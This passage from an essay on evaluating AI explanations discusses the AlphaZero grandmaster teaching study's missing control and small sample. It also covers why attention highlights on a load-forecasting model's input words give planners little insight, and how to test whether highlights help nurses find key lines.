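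The size of this effect is unknown because there was no control group, and scores can change even without any teaching. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which scores on questions about language models fell in every group, including the one with no tutorial. Lincroft and colleagues did use a comparison group in their own study. The 61 non-experts in it learned about language models with one of two interactive tools, but the difference in test scores between the groups was inconclusive.

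The chess team had a suitable control for the student network, the random positions, but not for the grandmasters. They could have added one without recruiting anyone. Each player would attempt puzzles for four concepts, study AlphaZero's solutions for two of them, and then attempt new puzzles for all four. Practice should improve the scores on all four concepts, so the effect of teaching is

$$\text{gain on taught concepts}-\text{gain on untaught concepts}.$$

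With four players and four puzzles per concept in each phase, this difference would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Even if the whole 22-point gain came from the concepts, a study this small would probably not detect it. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 16 players, and few people play chess at this level. The study does show that researchers can extract ideas from a model, present them to experts and measure the result. Schut and colleagues also call it a proof of concept.

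Matching AlphaZero's move is also an imperfect measure of understanding. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that in the last phase, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another, which counted as wrong. A correct first move can also come from a different plan. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn move in the first phase but missed an important follow-up with the queen, and then rejected AlphaZero's move in a last-phase puzzle on the same concept.

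In chess, agreeing with AlphaZero is good evidence of playing better, because the program is so much stronger than the players learning from it. But a planner who learns to agree with a load-forecasting model may be learning its mistakes, so researchers would have to score her forecasts against the actual load.

### Why "holiday" in dark shading isn't insight

The grandmasters saw much more than which squares mattered. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5, provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. The grandmaster moved it straight to e3. The pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable enough for White to sacrifice the queen later, a sacrifice that loses without that weakness. A heatmap might have shaded g5 and h6, but AlphaZero's calculations showed what each move leads to and how the alternatives turn out.

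An attention map of "Tomorrow is a public holiday" with a weight of 0.82 on "holiday" has nothing comparable. Even if deletion tests have confirmed that the forecast depends on this word more than on any other (claim 3), the planner still doesn't know whether the word raised or lowered the forecast, because attention weights are never negative. The same map could accompany a cut of 15% or, in a tourist region, a rise of 5%.

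A signed contribution, such as "holiday: −15%", would solve that problem but not the next one, which is how the words work together. Suppose the model handles "not" correctly, so that the change in the forecast, in per cent, is

$$\Delta=-15\,h\,(1-n),$$

where $h$ is 1 if the sentence contains "holiday" and $n$ is 1 if it contains "not". The word "holiday" lowers the forecast by 15% in one sentence and by nothing in the other. No single number for the word describes both, and a planner who learned "−15%" from the first sentence would be wrong about the second.

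The map also doesn't show what would have changed the output. It can shade only words in the sentence, so the planner can't learn from it that a model reacting only to "holiday" would ignore "All offices and factories are closed tomorrow".

Even a complete description of the model might not be true of electricity demand. For example, if most holidays in the training data fell in winter, the model might have learned to lower its evening forecast by far too much for summer holidays. The planner would have to check the load on past summer holidays to find this out.

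She also knew before she saw the map that holidays affect demand. The chess team tried to select concepts that were new to people and measured what the grandmasters could do beforehand. Planners would probably do so well on a similar first test of ordinary public holidays that they would have little left to learn. An explanation is more likely to teach them something about unusual cases, such as a working day between a holiday and a weekend. To check whether they had learned something, researchers could ask planners to forecast such days without the model, both before and after seeing the explanation, and compare the forecasts with the actual load. The test could also include types of day that the explanation doesn't cover.

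### Highlights as pointers

Designers could reply that highlights are meant to direct experts to passages they can interpret themselves, not to teach them anything. This is a reasonable aim for a long document, such as an admission note with one important line about a drug allergy. The highlight doesn't need to be faithful, because marking that line is useful to a nurse whether or not the model used the line.

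This modest claim still needs evidence that experts with highlights find the important information more often, or as often in less time. The test has to include documents where the highlights miss it, since drawing attention to one passage can take it away from another. As a made-up example, suppose nurses find the important line 85% of the time in plain text, 95% of the time when it is highlighted and 60% of the time when something else is. If the highlights cover the right line in 80% of notes, nurses find it in

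$$0.8\times 95\%+0.2\times 60\%=88\%$$

of them, a gain of 3 points. If the highlights are right in only 70% of notes, the figure drops to 84.5%, slightly worse than plain text.

Researchers should also compare the highlights with a simple alternative, such as a fixed list of keywords. If software that shades every "holiday" and "strike" in a control-room log helps planners just as much, researchers don't need to extract attention weights from a model.

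People may also read more into highlights than designers intend. Lincroft and colleagues cite research in which users systematically assumed that highlighted regions caused the output even when the model didn't rely on them. Designers who claim that their highlights only direct users' attention should ask users whether the forecast would change without the darkest word. If most users say yes, they are treating the shading as an explanation of the model, and the designers need to show by intervention that the explanation is correct.
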